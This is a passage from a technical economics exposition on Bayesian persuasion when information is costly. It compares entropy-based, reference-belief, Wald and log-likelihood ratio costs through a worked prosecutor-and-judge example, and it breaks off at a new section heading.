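The procedure also works when the sender makes further choices after the posterior is known. In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, Ozbek (2026) studies a principal who buys information for a biased agent and can then pay to reduce the agent's bias, for example through training or closer oversight. At each posterior, the principal pays either nothing or just enough to change the agent's decision. Ozbek finds the better option at each posterior, subtracts the price of the information, and concavifies the result. This works because the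 choice of how much to spend on reducing bias, like the price of the information, depends only on the posterior.

### Why the subtraction needs separability

Suppose that some function n of beliefs gives the sender's payoff from every signal as E_τ[n(μ)]. His payoff is also E_τ[v̂(μ)] − c, so

c = E_τ[v̂(μ)] − E_τ[n(μ)] = E_τ[v̂(μ) − n(μ)].

The cost is therefore the expected value of v̂ − n, a function of the posterior, so it is separable with that function as its price. Conversely, if the cost is separable with price κ, then the sender's payoff from every signal is the expected value of n = v̂ − κ. So a net value function exists exactly when the cost is separable.

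### As many posteriors as states are enough

The sender never needs more posteriors than there are states. With two states, suppose a signal leads to the posteriors 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Taking a small probability 2t away from 0.3 and adding t to each of the others leaves the average unchanged. The sender's payoff changes by

t[n(0.1) + n(0.5) − 2n(0.3)].

If the bracket is positive or zero, he can keep moving probability in this direction until 0.3 is no longer used. If it is negative, he can move probability the other way until either 0.1 or 0.5 is no longer used. In both cases he loses nothing and uses one fewer posterior.

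The same argument works for any number of states. A belief over N states is a list of N numbers, and any N + 1 such lists are linearly dependent. So there are numbers a_s, not all zero, with Σ_s a_s μ_s(ω) = 0 in every state ω. Summing over the states gives Σ_s a_s = 0. The sender can therefore change each probability τ(μ_s) by t·a_s without changing the total probability or the average posterior. His payoff changes in proportion to t, so he can choose the sign of t so that his payoff does not fall, then increase the size of t until some posterior has probability zero. He repeats this until at most N posteriors remain.

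This proof also depends on separability. If the cost of a posterior depended on the probabilities of the others, the payoff would not be proportional to t, and removing a posterior might lower the sender's payoff.

### The prosecutor pays for entropy

Let the cost of an investigation be k times the expected fall in entropy from the prior, with natural logarithms. With two states, entropy is

H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ),

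and we can use the unnormalised price k[H(0.3) − H(μ)], which gives every signal the same cost as the normalised one. The prosecutor's net value is

n(μ) = v̂(μ) + kH(μ) − kH(0.3).

The last term is the same at every posterior, so we can leave it out while drawing and subtract it at the end. The graph of the remaining terms, v̂ + kH, has two pieces. Below 0.5 the judge acquits, and the graph is the rising curve kH(μ). At 0.5 she starts to convict, so the graph jumps by 1 to 1 + k ln 2. From there it falls, because entropy is highest at 0.5.

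Each piece is concave, so a line can rise above the curve only by crossing the jump. Unless k is so large that the prosecutor buys no information, the highest line over the prior starts on the left-hand curve, at a belief m, and ends at the top of the jump. The upper posterior is therefore 0.5 whatever the value of k. It can't be higher, because a line that touches the right-hand piece above 0.5 must slope downwards, while a line that touches the left-hand curve must slope upwards. Making the judge more certain of guilt than she needs to be would cost the prosecutor money without benefiting him.

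At m, the line must be tangent to the curve. If it cut through the curve instead, some nearby starting point would give a higher line. The slope of entropy is H′(μ) = ln((1 − μ)/μ), so tangency requires

k ln((1 − m)/m) · (½ − m) = 1 + k ln 2 − kH(m).

The left side is the rise of the tangent between m and 0.5, and the right side is the difference in height between the two ends of the line. When we write out H(m), every term in which m multiplies a logarithm cancels. What is left is

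−(k/2) ln(m(1 − m)) = 1 + k ln 2,

which rearranges to

m(1 − m) = ¼ exp(−2/k).

The lower posterior is the smaller solution, m = ½[1 − √(1 − exp(−2/k))].

For k = 2, the right side of the condition is 0.092 and m is 0.102. The posteriors 0.102 and 0.5 average to the prior of 0.3 with weights 0.503 and 0.497, so the judge convicts with probability 0.497. The formula for π then implies that the investigation produces the incriminating message with probability 0.5 × 0.497/0.3 = 0.828 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.497/0.7 = 0.355 if he is innocent. The expected fall in entropy is 0.100, so the investigation costs 0.200 and the prosecutor's payoff is 0.297.

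The table repeats the calculation for other values of k.

| k | Lower posterior | Probability of conviction | Expected fall in entropy | Cost | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.596 | 0.186 | 0.093 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.570 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.419 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.497 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 0.303 | 0.040 | 0.199 | 0.104 |
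| 10 | 0.287 | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.004 |

As k rises, the lower posterior moves up towards the prior of 0.3. It reaches the prior when ¼ exp(−2/k) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, that is, when k = −2/ln 0.84, or about 11.5. When k is at or above this value, the tangent point lies at or above the prior, so the concavification coincides with the graph at 0.3 and the prosecutor acquires no information.

For any positive k, the judge is no longer certain of innocence when she acquits, as she was when information had no cost. At k = 2, the investigation produces the exculpatory message for 17 percent of guilty defendants. The slope of entropy grows without limit near 0, so the final move to certainty always adds more cost than benefit. The prosecutor accepts a lower conviction rate in exchange for a less costly investigation.

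This depends on the measure of uncertainty. With residual variance, H(μ) = 2μ(1 − μ), the same tangency argument gives m = ½ − 1/√(2k). This is zero at k = 2 and would be negative for any smaller k, so up to k = 2 the line starts at 0 and the prosecutor's optimal signal still sometimes proves innocence. He stops acquiring information at k = 12.5. The upper posterior is 0.5 under both measures.

### When the prior changes

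Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.2 instead of 0.3, and k is still 2. The function v̂ + kH does not depend on the prior, so the same line touches its graph at 0.102 and 0.5. Since 0.2 also lies between these two posteriors, they remain optimal, and only their probabilities change. The judge now reaches 0.5 with probability (0.2 − 0.102)/(0.5 − 0.102) ≈ 0.245, about half as often as before.

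The optimal investigation now produces the incriminating message with probability 0.613 if the defendant is guilty and 0.153 if he is innocent, compared with 0.828 and 0.355 before. The prosecutor's payoff falls to 0.083. The same two posteriors are optimal for every prior between 0.102 and 0.5, and outside that range the prosecutor does not investigate.

Uniform separability produces this result. When the same measure H sets the cost at every prior, the prior enters the net value only through the constant −kH(μ0). Changing the prior moves the whole graph up or down without altering its shape, so the line touches it at the same posteriors. With more than two states, the same posteriors remain optimal at any new prior that is a weighted average of them.

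A separable cost that is not uniform need not behave this way. Suppose an investigation costs 0.8|f2 − f1|, where f2 and f1 are the probabilities of the message "guilty" for guilty and innocent defendants. At the prior of 0.3, the best investigation leads to the posteriors 0 and 0.5. It results in a conviction with probability 0.6 and costs 0.457, so the prosecutor's payoff is 0.143. At the prior of 0.2, the investigation with those posteriors results in a conviction with probability 0.4 but costs 0.6. No other investigation is worth its cost at this prior either, so the prosecutor does not investigate, even though 0.2 lies between 0 and 0.5.

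Caplin and colleagues call the invariance property "locally invariant posteriors" and combine it with a similar requirement for when some actions are removed. They prove that if a decision maker's choices fit a separable cost and satisfy this property, then they also fit a uniformly separable one. The converse holds under a regularity condition. They point out that the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices between two options, has the same property. In that model, a person gathers evidence until her belief reaches one of two thresholds, which do not depend on her initial belief.

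### When information becomes more expensive

In the trial, a higher k always makes the investigation less informative. The prosecutor is worse off, but the judge's payoff does not change, because she is still indifferent between the verdicts whenever she convicts. Gentzkow and Kamenica ask which of these effects hold for any number of states, any preferences and any measure of uncertainty.

The sender always loses from a higher k, or at best breaks even, because whatever signal he chooses at the higher k would have cost him no more at the lower one. His payoff before subtracting the cost also cannot rise. To see this, let k1 be smaller than k2. Let B1 and B2 be the sender's expected payoffs before costs from the signals he chooses at k1 and k2, and let I1 and I2 be the expected falls in uncertainty. Since each signal is optimal at its own k,

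B1 − k1·I1 ≥ B2 − k1·I2,

B2 − k2·I2 ≥ B1 − k2·I1.

Adding the two inequalities gives (k2 − k1)(I1 − I2) ≥ 0, so I2 is at most I1. The first inequality then shows that B2 is at most B1.

The same inequalities imply that, if the optimal signal at each k is unique, a higher k never leads the sender to a more informative signal. Suppose instead that the two signals differ and the one chosen at k2 is Blackwell more informative. Its fall in uncertainty would then be at least as large, so I1 and I2 would have to be equal. The inequalities would make B1 and B2 equal too, so both signals would be optimal at k1, which contradicts uniqueness. This argument needs only a cost that is proportional to k and never lower for a more informative signal, so it also covers many costs that are not separable.

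This does not mean that the signal must become less informative, since two signals may be impossible to rank. With two states and a strictly convex price function, however, it must. Suppose that raising k from k1 to k2 moves the optimal posteriors from a and b to a′ and b′, with a′ below a. Let L be the line that is nowhere below the net value at k1 and meets it at a and b, and let L′ be the corresponding line for k2, a′ and b′. The increase in k adds g(μ) = −(k2 − k1)κ(μ) to the net value, and g is strictly concave. At a′ and b′ the net value at k2 equals L′ and is at most L + g, so L′ is at most L + g there. Because L and L′ are straight and g is strictly concave, L′ is strictly below L + g everywhere between a′ and b′, including at a. But the net value at k2 equals L + g at a, so it is above L′ there, which contradicts the definition of L′. Hence a′ cannot be below a and, by the same argument,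 b′ cannot be above b.

Ozbek proves a more limited version, for signals whose two posteriors move away from the prior in fixed proportion. He also notes that the optimal posteriors can jump when a parameter changes slightly. This happens with the cost k|f2 − f1|. At the prior of 0.3, the prosecutor chooses the posteriors 0 and 0.5 for every k below 1.05 and does not investigate for any k above it.

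With two states, the receiver cannot gain when information becomes more costly, because she gets a less informative signal. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with more states in which she does gain. The state has two parts, a horizontal one (left or right) and a vertical one (up or down), and all four combinations are equally likely. For each part, the receiver can either guess or choose a middle option. The sender gets 2 if the receiver takes the middle option on the horizontal part and guesses the vertical part correctly, 0 if she takes the middle option on both, and 1 otherwise.

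When information is free, the sender fully reveals the vertical part, reveals nothing about the horizontal part, and always gets 2. Once he has to pay for information, information about the horizontal part gives him another way to avoid the outcome worth 0, by drawing the receiver away from the middle option. Gentzkow and Kamenica find that if k is positive but small, and the receiver's payoffs are chosen suitably, the best signal reveals something about the horizontal part. They also assume that the receiver cares much more about the horizontal part than the vertical one, so she is better off than when information was free.

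More recent work suggests that stronger general conclusions are hard to obtain. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, study senders whose payoff depends only on the average value of the state under the posterior. They identify exactly which changes in the sender's payoff function never lead to a strictly less informative signal, whatever the prior. One such change is adding a convex function, and lowering k adds a convex function to the net value. To guarantee a more informative signal, the payoff function must also have a particular shape, a condition they call demanding. They expect that conclusions of this kind about costly information acquisition "will prove elusive". If the payoff can depend on more than the average, they find that no such conclusions hold except in trivial cases.

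### Common mistakes

- Concavifying before subtracting the price. This gives the posteriors that are optimal when information is free, 0 and 0.5 in the trial. At k = 2 the investigation that induces them costs 0.390 and leaves the prosecutor with 0.210, compared with the 0.297 he could have had. He would also conclude that no investigation is worthwhile once k exceeds about 3.1, when in fact some investigation pays until k reaches 11.5.

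- Checking the curvature only near the prior. For every positive k, the prosecutor's net value is strictly concave around 0.3, yet at k = 2 he gains from an investigation because of the jump at 0.5. Ozbek's lemma gives the correct test, which is whether the concavification equals the net value at the prior, although his explanation of it refers to local concavity.

- Letting the sender choose the receiver's action. In models of attention, where one person both learns and acts, Caplin and colleagues draw a separate net curve for each action and use whichever is highest at each belief. Doing this for the prosecutor would have the judge convict at every belief. In a persuasion problem, the curve for an action counts only at the beliefs where the receiver would choose it.

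- Forgetting the constant. At k = 2, the line over the graph of v̂ + kH has a height of 1.518 at the prior. The prosecutor's payoff is what remains after subtracting kH(0.3) = 1.222, which is 0.297 before rounding the two heights.

- Mixing units of entropy. Entropy in bits uses logarithms to base 2 and is 1.443 times as large as entropy with natural logarithms, so k = 2 in bits corresponds to k = 2.885 here. The lower posterior is then 0.146 and the probability of conviction 0.434. To two decimals, these are the figures that Gentzkow and Kamenica report for k = 2, although they define entropy with natural logarithms and measure its fall from a uniform reference belief instead of the prior. Their result that the prosecutor buys nothing at k = 10 also fits entropy in bits measured from the prior. With natural logarithms he would still buy the small investigation in the last row of the table.

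## Choosing between costs on beliefs and costs on experiments

The entropy calculations in the trial measured the fall in uncertainty from the prior, so the cost of an investigation depended on what the prosecutor and the judge believed before it began. At the prior of 0.3, the investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones lowers entropy by 0.195 on average. At a prior of 0.01, it lowers entropy by only 0.008, because the judge is already almost certain of innocence. The investigation would therefore cost less than a twentieth as much at the lower prior, even though the prosecutor would issue the same subpoenas and send the same samples to the same laboratory.

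Gentzkow and Kamenica consider it wrong to assume that a signal's cost depends on the prior when the cost represents resources, as in a drug trial. They add that even which of two signals costs more could depend on the prior. Suppose one test proves guilt for half of all guilty defendants, and another proves innocence for half of all innocent ones. If cost is the expected reduction in entropy, the first test costs 0.215 and the second 0.162 when the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. At a prior of 0.7 the two costs swap, although neither test has changed.

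### Measuring from a fixed reference belief

Gentzkow and Kamenica define a signal's cost using a fixed *reference belief*, μ*, which need not be anyone's prior. The cost is the expected fall in uncertainty for a hypothetical observer who starts from μ* and watches the same investigation as the judge. Since μ* never changes, a given signal has the same cost whatever the judge believes.

To concavify, the sender has to express this cost in terms of the judge's posteriors, and that takes two conversions. The first concerns beliefs. If the judge starts from μ0 and reaches the posterior μ, the observer who saw the same message must hold the belief

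m(μ)(ω) = [μ(ω) μ*(ω)/μ0(ω)] / w(μ), where w(μ) = Σ_ω μ(ω) μ*(ω)/μ0(ω).

Dividing the judge's posterior by μ0 removes her prior, multiplying by μ* adds the observer's, and dividing by w makes the result sum to one. The calculation doesn't require knowing which signal or message the judge and observer saw. Gentzkow and Kamenica take this map from Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara's work on persuasion between people with different priors.

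The second conversion concerns probabilities, because the judge and the observer also disagree about how likely each message is. For the observer, message s has probability

Σ_ω π(s|ω) μ*(ω) = Σ_ω [μ_s(ω) τ(μ_s)/μ0(ω)] μ*(ω) = τ(μ_s) w(μ_s).

So w is also the factor that turns the judge's probability of a message into the observer's. The expected fall in the observer's uncertainty is therefore

c = Σ_s τ(μ_s) w(μ_s) [H(μ*) − H(m(μ_s))],

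which is an expected price under the judge's own distribution of posteriors, with

κ(μ) = w(μ) [H(μ*) − H(m(μ))].

Concavification therefore works as before.

With a reference belief of 0.5, the investigation above looks like this from the two starting points:

| Message | Judge's posterior | Observer's posterior | Judge's probability | Observer's probability | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| incriminating | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.714 | 1.190 |
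| exculpatory | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.714 |

The observer's entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.611 if the first message is sent and to 0 if the second is sent. Weighting the two falls by the observer's probabilities of the messages gives a cost of 0.257.

In the December 2013 version of their paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica leave out w. They subtract H(μ*) − H(m(μ)) from the sender's payoff and average over the judge's probabilities, which would make this investigation cost 0.327. Their main result still holds when w is included, because each posterior can still be assigned a cost, but their formula for that cost is wrong whenever the prior differs from the reference belief.

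### The prosecutor's problem with the corrected price

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, the prior stays at 0.3, the reference belief is 0.5, and the cost is the expected fall in entropy multiplied by k = 2. They report optimal posteriors of 0.15 and 0.5 and a conviction rate of 43 percent.

To redo the calculation, let G(μ) = w(μ)H(m(μ)). The average of w is one under every Bayes plausible distribution, so the term in H(μ*) adds the same amount to the cost of every signal, and the prosecutor can concavify v̂ + kG. As before, the upper posterior is 0.5, and the line from the lower posterior q to the top of the jump must be tangent to the curve at q:

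k G′(q)(½ − q) = 1 + k[G(½) − G(q)].

With m standing for the observer's probability of guilt, the slope is

G′(μ) = −(5/3) ln m(μ) + (5/7) ln(1 − m(μ)).

At k = 2 both sides equal 1.490 when q is 0.1315.

| Signal | Lower posterior | Probability of conviction | Cost | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.15 | 0.429 | 0.172 | 0.257 |
| Optimum with w | 0.13 | 0.457 | 0.198 | 0.259 |

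The prosecutor would lose less than one percent of his payoff by using the reported signal, because payoffs are nearly flat around an optimum.

The formula without w reproduces the reported figures, but so does entropy in bits measured from the prior. Without w, the prosecutor would investigate whenever k is below about 12.2, which does not fit the reported result for k = 10. With the corrected cost, the threshold is about 10.2, so he would still investigate at k = 10, but fewer than one defendant in a hundred would be convicted.

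### Why most uniformly separable costs cannot come from experiments

Denti and colleagues formalize Gentzkow and Kamenica's worry in a theorem. They start with a cost for every experiment and define the cost of a distribution of posteriors as the lowest cost of any experiment that produces it. They show that a cost on posteriors can arise in this way exactly when it treats two distributions alike whenever the same experiments produce them, each from its own prior. For example, the investigation in the first table leads to posteriors of 0 or 0.5 from a prior of 0.3, and to 0 or 0.023 from a prior of 0.01. Although these distributions are very different, the laboratory does the same work to produce both, so they must have the same cost.

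If a uniformly separable cost has a measure of uncertainty H that is finite and continuous at every belief, including certainty, it can depend on the experiment alone only if it is always zero. Suppose the experiment is fixed and the prior approaches certainty of innocence. The uncertainty of the prior then approaches H(0). The posterior is also close to 0 with probability close to one, so expected uncertainty after the experiment approaches H(0) too, and the cost, which is the difference between the two, approaches zero. A cost that depends only on the experiment does not change with the prior, so the cost of every experiment must be zero.

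This rules out entropy and residual variance measured from the prior, but not separable costs in general, because |f2 − f1| and every other cost that passes Cheng and Kim's check are costs on experiments.

Denti and colleagues repair the cost by picking a reference prior and charging each experiment, at every prior, what it originally cost at the reference prior. For a uniformly separable cost, the result is Gentzkow and Kamenica's reference-belief cost, and the general formula Denti and colleagues derive for it contains the factor w. They prove that the repair preserves separability and convexity, so a modeller who likes the entropy cost can keep most of its convenience.

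The repair adds a parameter, the reference belief. The same investigation costs 0.257 when measured from a reference belief of 0.5, 0.195 from 0.3 and 0.008 from 0.01. Denti and colleagues use the uniform belief, but this is a convention, and the theory does not determine which reference belief would match a real laboratory's fees.

Under the reference-belief cost, the optimal posteriors also depend on the prior. With entropy measured from the prior and k = 2, the prosecutor's optimal posteriors are 0.102 and 0.5 whether the prior is 0.3 or 0.2. With entropy measured from 0.5, his lower posterior rises from 0.13 to 0.15 when the prior falls from 0.3 to 0.2. He then gets convictions for 15 percent of defendants, compared with about 25 percent under the prior-based cost. He needs more information to get a conviction when the prior is lower, and the reference-belief cost of an experiment does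 not fall as the prior approaches certainty.

### A bargaining game in which the choice matters

In the trial, the prior is a fixed number that everyone knows. In many games, one player's prior is a conjecture about what another player is doing, and the two kinds of cost can then lead to different equilibria. Denti and colleagues illustrate this with a game from a 2020 paper by Doron Ravid.

A seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, at price t, of a good worth v to the buyer. The offer is a long contract with many add-ons, so the buyer has to spend effort or hire a consultant to work out what t is. The state is the price, and her prior is her belief about the seller's strategy.

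Suppose first that the buyer's cost of information is k times the expected fall in entropy from her prior. Then any price up to v can be charged in an equilibrium where trade is certain. Suppose the buyer is sure that the seller will charge some such price. Her belief has zero entropy, which no message can reduce, so every experiment has zero cost, including checking the contract. She buys if the price is the one she expected and refuses otherwise. The seller's best response is to charge that price, which confirms her belief. The model therefore predicts almost nothing about how the buyer and seller divide the gains from trade.

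Ravid narrows the set of equilibria to "credible" ones, which survive when the seller's strategy trembles slightly and puts some probability on every price. Trade sometimes fails in these equilibria. If k is less than v, then in one of them the seller charges v and the buyer accepts with probability 1 − k/v.

Denti and colleagues replace the entropy cost with any cost on experiments that is zero for uninformative experiments and positive for all others, which makes a refinement unnecessary. If trade were certain, the buyer would have no reason to acquire costly information, since she would buy regardless. She would accept any price, so the seller would charge the highest one available, which she would be better off refusing. So in every equilibrium trade sometimes fails. Similar arguments show that whenever trade has a positive probability, the buyer gets a positive surplus and the seller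 randomises between prices below v and prices above it.

Inattention makes trade inefficient in both models. The models differ in how the seller behaves and, when both sides know v, in whether the buyer gains anything. Denti and colleagues let the seller choose among 2v/3, v and 2v, and give the buyer an entropy cost measured from the uniform belief over those prices. An equilibrium with trade exists when k is below about 1.57v. In that equilibrium, the buyer's probability of accepting is inversely proportional to the price, so the seller is indifferent among all three prices. *Flexible Learning via Noise Reduction* (2025) likewise obtains a unique outcome in a bilateral trade model, with a cost that comes directly from the statistical process of reducing noise.

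### When the objection has no force

Denti and colleagues accept that the difference between the two kinds of cost is negligible when one person acquires information from a fixed prior, and in fact there is no difference in that case. At a given μ0, any cost on distributions of posteriors defines a cost on experiments, because each experiment can be assigned the cost of the distribution of posteriors it produces at μ0. An analyst therefore can't tell which kind of cost the sender faces from a single persuasion problem with a known common prior. The choice matters when the analyst compares cases with different priors, or when the prior depends on what the players do.

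### Sequential sampling as a reason for costs to depend on the prior

A second reply is that the cost can reasonably depend on the prior even for physical experiments. The case for a prior-free cost assumes that the sender runs one experiment and stops. A drug company can instead run a small trial, look at the results, and decide whether to run another. Its expected spending then depends on which results it expects, and therefore on its prior.

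An example from Denti and colleagues can be applied to the trial. Suppose a free screening test flags half of all guilty defendants and never flags an innocent one, while any more informative test costs 1. To learn the truth for certain, the prosecutor should run the free test first and pay for a conclusive test only if the first flags nothing. He avoids the payment with probability μ0/2, so certainty costs him 1 − μ0/2 on average. This average is 0.85 at the prior of 0.3 and 0.9 at a prior of 0.2, even though each test's fee is fixed.

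Bloedel and Zhong (2025) build a general theory on this idea in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*. They distinguish the *direct cost* of each experiment from the *indirect cost*, which is the lowest expected total when the learner can acquire the same information in steps. In a 2021 version, they show that an indirect cost is uniformly posterior separable if it meets a fairly mild smoothness condition. They also show that this requires a direct cost under which learning through a stream of tiny, normally distributed pieces of evidence never costs more than learning in one go, and all such streams that lead to the same information cost the same. Hébert and Woodford had earlier derived uniformly separable costs from a more restricted sequential problem.

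The clearest case is a result of Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack for two states. A learner watches a noisy process that drifts one way if the defendant is guilty and the other way if he is innocent, and she pays a constant amount per unit of time until she stops. Up to a scale factor, the expected cost of the resulting signal is

μ0 D(guilty‖innocent) + (1 − μ0) D(innocent‖guilty),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of messages in the two states. D(guilty‖innocent) is the average strength of the evidence for guilt, in units of log-likelihood, when the defendant is guilty. Each term is proportional to the time the learner needs if that state is the true one, and the prior weights the two times. This *Wald cost*, named after the statistician who founded sequential analysis, is uniformly posterior separable. It escapes Denti and colleagues' theorem because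 its measure of uncertainty is not finite at certainty.

Bloedel and Zhong reach the same formula from a direct cost equal to the larger of the two divergences. For very weak evidence, the two divergences are almost equal, so the larger one is close to their weighted average. A learner who splits an experiment into many weak pieces therefore incurs the weighted average. The investigation that moves the belief from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 has divergences of 0.481 and 0.565, so it costs 0.565 if the prosecutor runs it all at once and 0.540 if he proceeds in tiny steps.

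This rescues less than it first seems to. Bloedel and Zhong prove that if the direct cost does not depend on beliefs, the indirect cost is uniformly separable only when there are two states and the cost is the symmetric Wald cost. Denti and colleagues extend their impossibility result to experiments run in sequence. With two states and standard regularity conditions, no sequence of any length generates a nonzero uniformly separable cost whose H is finite and continuous, so entropy is still ruled out.

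The derivations that produce entropy let the cost of each step depend on what the learner believes at that step. In the simplest of them, each step already costs the expected fall in H, so the total does too. Denti and colleagues reply that this is circular, because it explains why the total cost depends on the prior by assuming, without explanation, that the cost of each step depends on current beliefs. For laboratory work the reply seems right, since a technician charges the same whatever the client believes. For attention, a cost that depends on beliefs is easier to accept, since what people already expect may well affect how hard a report is to take in.

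Denti and colleagues also show that if a cost comes from sequential experiments with fixed fees, the cost of a given experiment must be concave in the prior. The expected cost of any one sampling plan is linear in the prior, because it is the average of the plan's expected costs in each state, weighted by the prior. The learner picks the cheapest plan at each prior, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the entropy cost meets it but cannot come from such experiments.

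### The log-likelihood ratio cost

Instead of repairing the entropy cost, one can ask what properties the cost of producing information should have and see which formula follows. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz do this in *The Cost of Information*. Apart from a technical continuity condition, they impose three axioms on a cost defined on experiments:

- experiments that are equally informative in Blackwell's sense cost the same;
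- two experiments whose results are independent, given the state, cost the sum of their separate costs;
- dilution, the requirement that running an experiment with probability α costs α times as much.

The distinctive second axiom means that surveying 100 customers costs ten times as much as surveying ten. The paper presents it as the informational version of constant marginal cost, a natural benchmark that may fail where fixed costs are large.

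The only costs that satisfy these axioms are weighted sums of Kullback–Leibler divergences,

c = Σ_{i,j} β_ij D(i‖j),

with one coefficient β_ij for each ordered pair of states. A larger β_ij means that it is more expensive to produce evidence against j when the truth is i. A doctor might need a large coefficient for two viral infections and a small one for a viral and a bacterial infection.

This is the *log-likelihood ratio cost*. With two states and a common coefficient β, its normalised price is

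κ(μ) = β (μ − μ0) [ln(μ/(1 − μ)) − ln(μ0/(1 − μ0))] / (μ0(1 − μ0)).

The cost of a posterior is proportional to the change in the probability of guilt multiplied by the change in its log odds. With a prior of 0.3 and β = 1, the posterior 0.1 costs 1.286 and the posterior 0.5 costs 0.807. An investigation that leads to each half the time costs their average, 1.046.

The log odds grow without limit in magnitude as the posterior approaches 0 or 1, so certainty has an infinite cost. The additivity axiom requires this. A signal that reveals the state is exactly as informative as two independent copies of itself, so its cost must equal twice its cost. The cost must therefore be zero or infinite, and zero would make all information free. For this reason, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz consider only signals that never rule out a state. The prosecutor's best investigation when information is free sometimes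 proves innocence, so it has no finite cost here.

He can still persuade the judge. The tangency argument puts the upper posterior at 0.5 and the lower posterior q where

(0.3 − q)(0.5 − q)/(q(1 − q)) + 0.2 ln((1 − q)/q) = 0.21/β.

When β is 0.1, q is 0.068. The prosecutor gets a conviction 54 percent of the time, and his payoff is 0.403 after subtracting the experiment's cost of 0.134. He stops investigating when β reaches about 1.24.

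The entropy cost and the log-likelihood ratio cost treat repeated experiments very differently. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80 percent of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Entropy starts at 0.693, and one toss lowers it by 0.193. Since further tosses can't lower it below zero, a million tosses cost at most 3.6 times as much as one under the entropy cost, compared with a million times as much under the log-likelihood ratio cost.

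With many states, the entropy cost also does not depend on how similar the states are. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz discuss an experiment in which people see 100 red and blue dots and say which colour is more common. When every count is equally likely, the entropy cost implies that people are as accurate with 51 blue dots as with 99. In practice, accuracy rises smoothly with the difference between the number of red and blue dots. Their cost reproduces that pattern when each β_ij is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between states i and j.

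The log-likelihood ratio cost is the cost of running an experiment in a single step. Bloedel and Zhong show that a learner who can proceed in several steps can sometimes get the same information at a lower expected cost. For example, at a prior of 0.7, the prosecutor could replicate the investigation that costs 1.046 through many tiny experiments with an expected total cost of 1.013. Their alternative, *Total Information*, multiplies each coefficient by the prior probability of the state in which the evidence arises. Under this cost, splitting an experiment, in sequence or in parallel, never lowers the total. The symmetric two-state version is the Wald cost.

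### Which cost for which application

The table applies four formulas to the investigation that leads from the prior of 0.3 to the posteriors 0.1 and 0.5, and to the same investigation at two lower priors. Each row's scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Cost | Prior 0.3 | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.01 | Full revelation at prior 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy from the prior | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.611 |
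| Entropy from a reference belief of 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.693 |
| Log-likelihood ratio, β = 1 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 | infinite |
| Wald | 0.540 | 0.557 | 0.564 | infinite |

For one persuasion problem with a known common prior, only the last column of figures is relevant. The log-likelihood ratio and Wald costs fit better than entropy if all evidence is statistical and more certainty always takes more data, but they are the wrong choice if a DNA test can reveal the truth for a finite fee.

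The cost should depend on the experiment alone when the sender pays for an experiment of fixed design and the analyst wants to compare priors or let the prior arise from other players' choices. Examples include a trial whose protocol sets the number of patients in advance, a consultant's flat fee, and the monitoring of an employee whose effort is itself a choice. The log-likelihood ratio cost suits cases where independent repetitions each cost the same. An entropy cost computed from a reference belief suits cases where learning the state with certainty has a finite cost, but the analyst then has to defend the reference belief or show that the conclusions do not depend on it.

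If the sender can see results as they arrive and stop at any time, the cost should depend on the prior mildly, as the Wald cost does. Freedom to stop can change which experiment is better. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares two sources of labels for a yes-or-no question. Each label from a crowd is right 75 percent of the time. Labels from an expert pool are blank nine times in ten and otherwise right 99.9 percent of the time. With exactly twenty labels, the crowd has the lower error rate, 0.9 percent against 6.1 percent for the experts. With freedom to stop and an average of twenty labels, the experts have the lower error rate, 0.0005 percent against 0.0017 percent for the crowd.

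Li and Liu also derive the cost per copy of producing a signal in bulk by sampling one source at a constant cost per observation. With two states, it is a weighted sum of the two divergences, as in the Wald cost, and therefore separable. With three or more states, the cost in each state depends on whichever alternative takes the most observations to rule out, so separability generally fails. Suppose the sender publicly tosses a coin to choose between two signals with different hardest alternatives. The divergences average out, so the largest number of observations required is below the average of the two signals' separate maximums, whereas a separable cost would have to equal that average. These costs belong to a wider family in Bordoli and Iijima's *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence* (2025), which requires only that producing two independent signals together costs no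 more than producing them separately.

Entropy measured from the prior is best justified when the information already exists and the cost is the effort of taking it in. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz use the example of a newspaper, where their cost describes the work of finding the news and entropy describes the reader's effort in reading it. Bloedel and Zhong agree, because among uniformly separable costs that stay finite at certainty, entropy is the only one that lets a reader ignore irrelevant distinctions at no cost. If she wants to know only whether a candidate is right-wing, her cost does not depend on how she divides the remaining probability between left and centre.

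Denti and colleagues do not accept this division. They argue that a level of attention can also be treated as an experiment, with the content of the report as the state and mental effort as the cost. They regard the choice between the two kinds of cost as an empirical question. Ravid's game supports their view to some extent, because the buyer's task is to read a contract, yet an entropy cost measured from her prior still leaves the price undetermined. When the prior is an equilibrium conjecture, a cost on experiments is the safer assumption even for attention.

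## Kolotilin's linear programme and the price test for an optimum

Concavification is hard to use when there are many states. If the state can be any number between 0 and 1, the set of beliefs is infinite-dimensional. The alternative is to guess a signal and then prove that no other signal does better. Kolotilin's *Optimal information disclosure* (2018) shows how to do this with linear programming when information is free. The proof assigns a number to each state, and the same kind of proof works for costly signals if the cost is separable.

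### A school that sells its student

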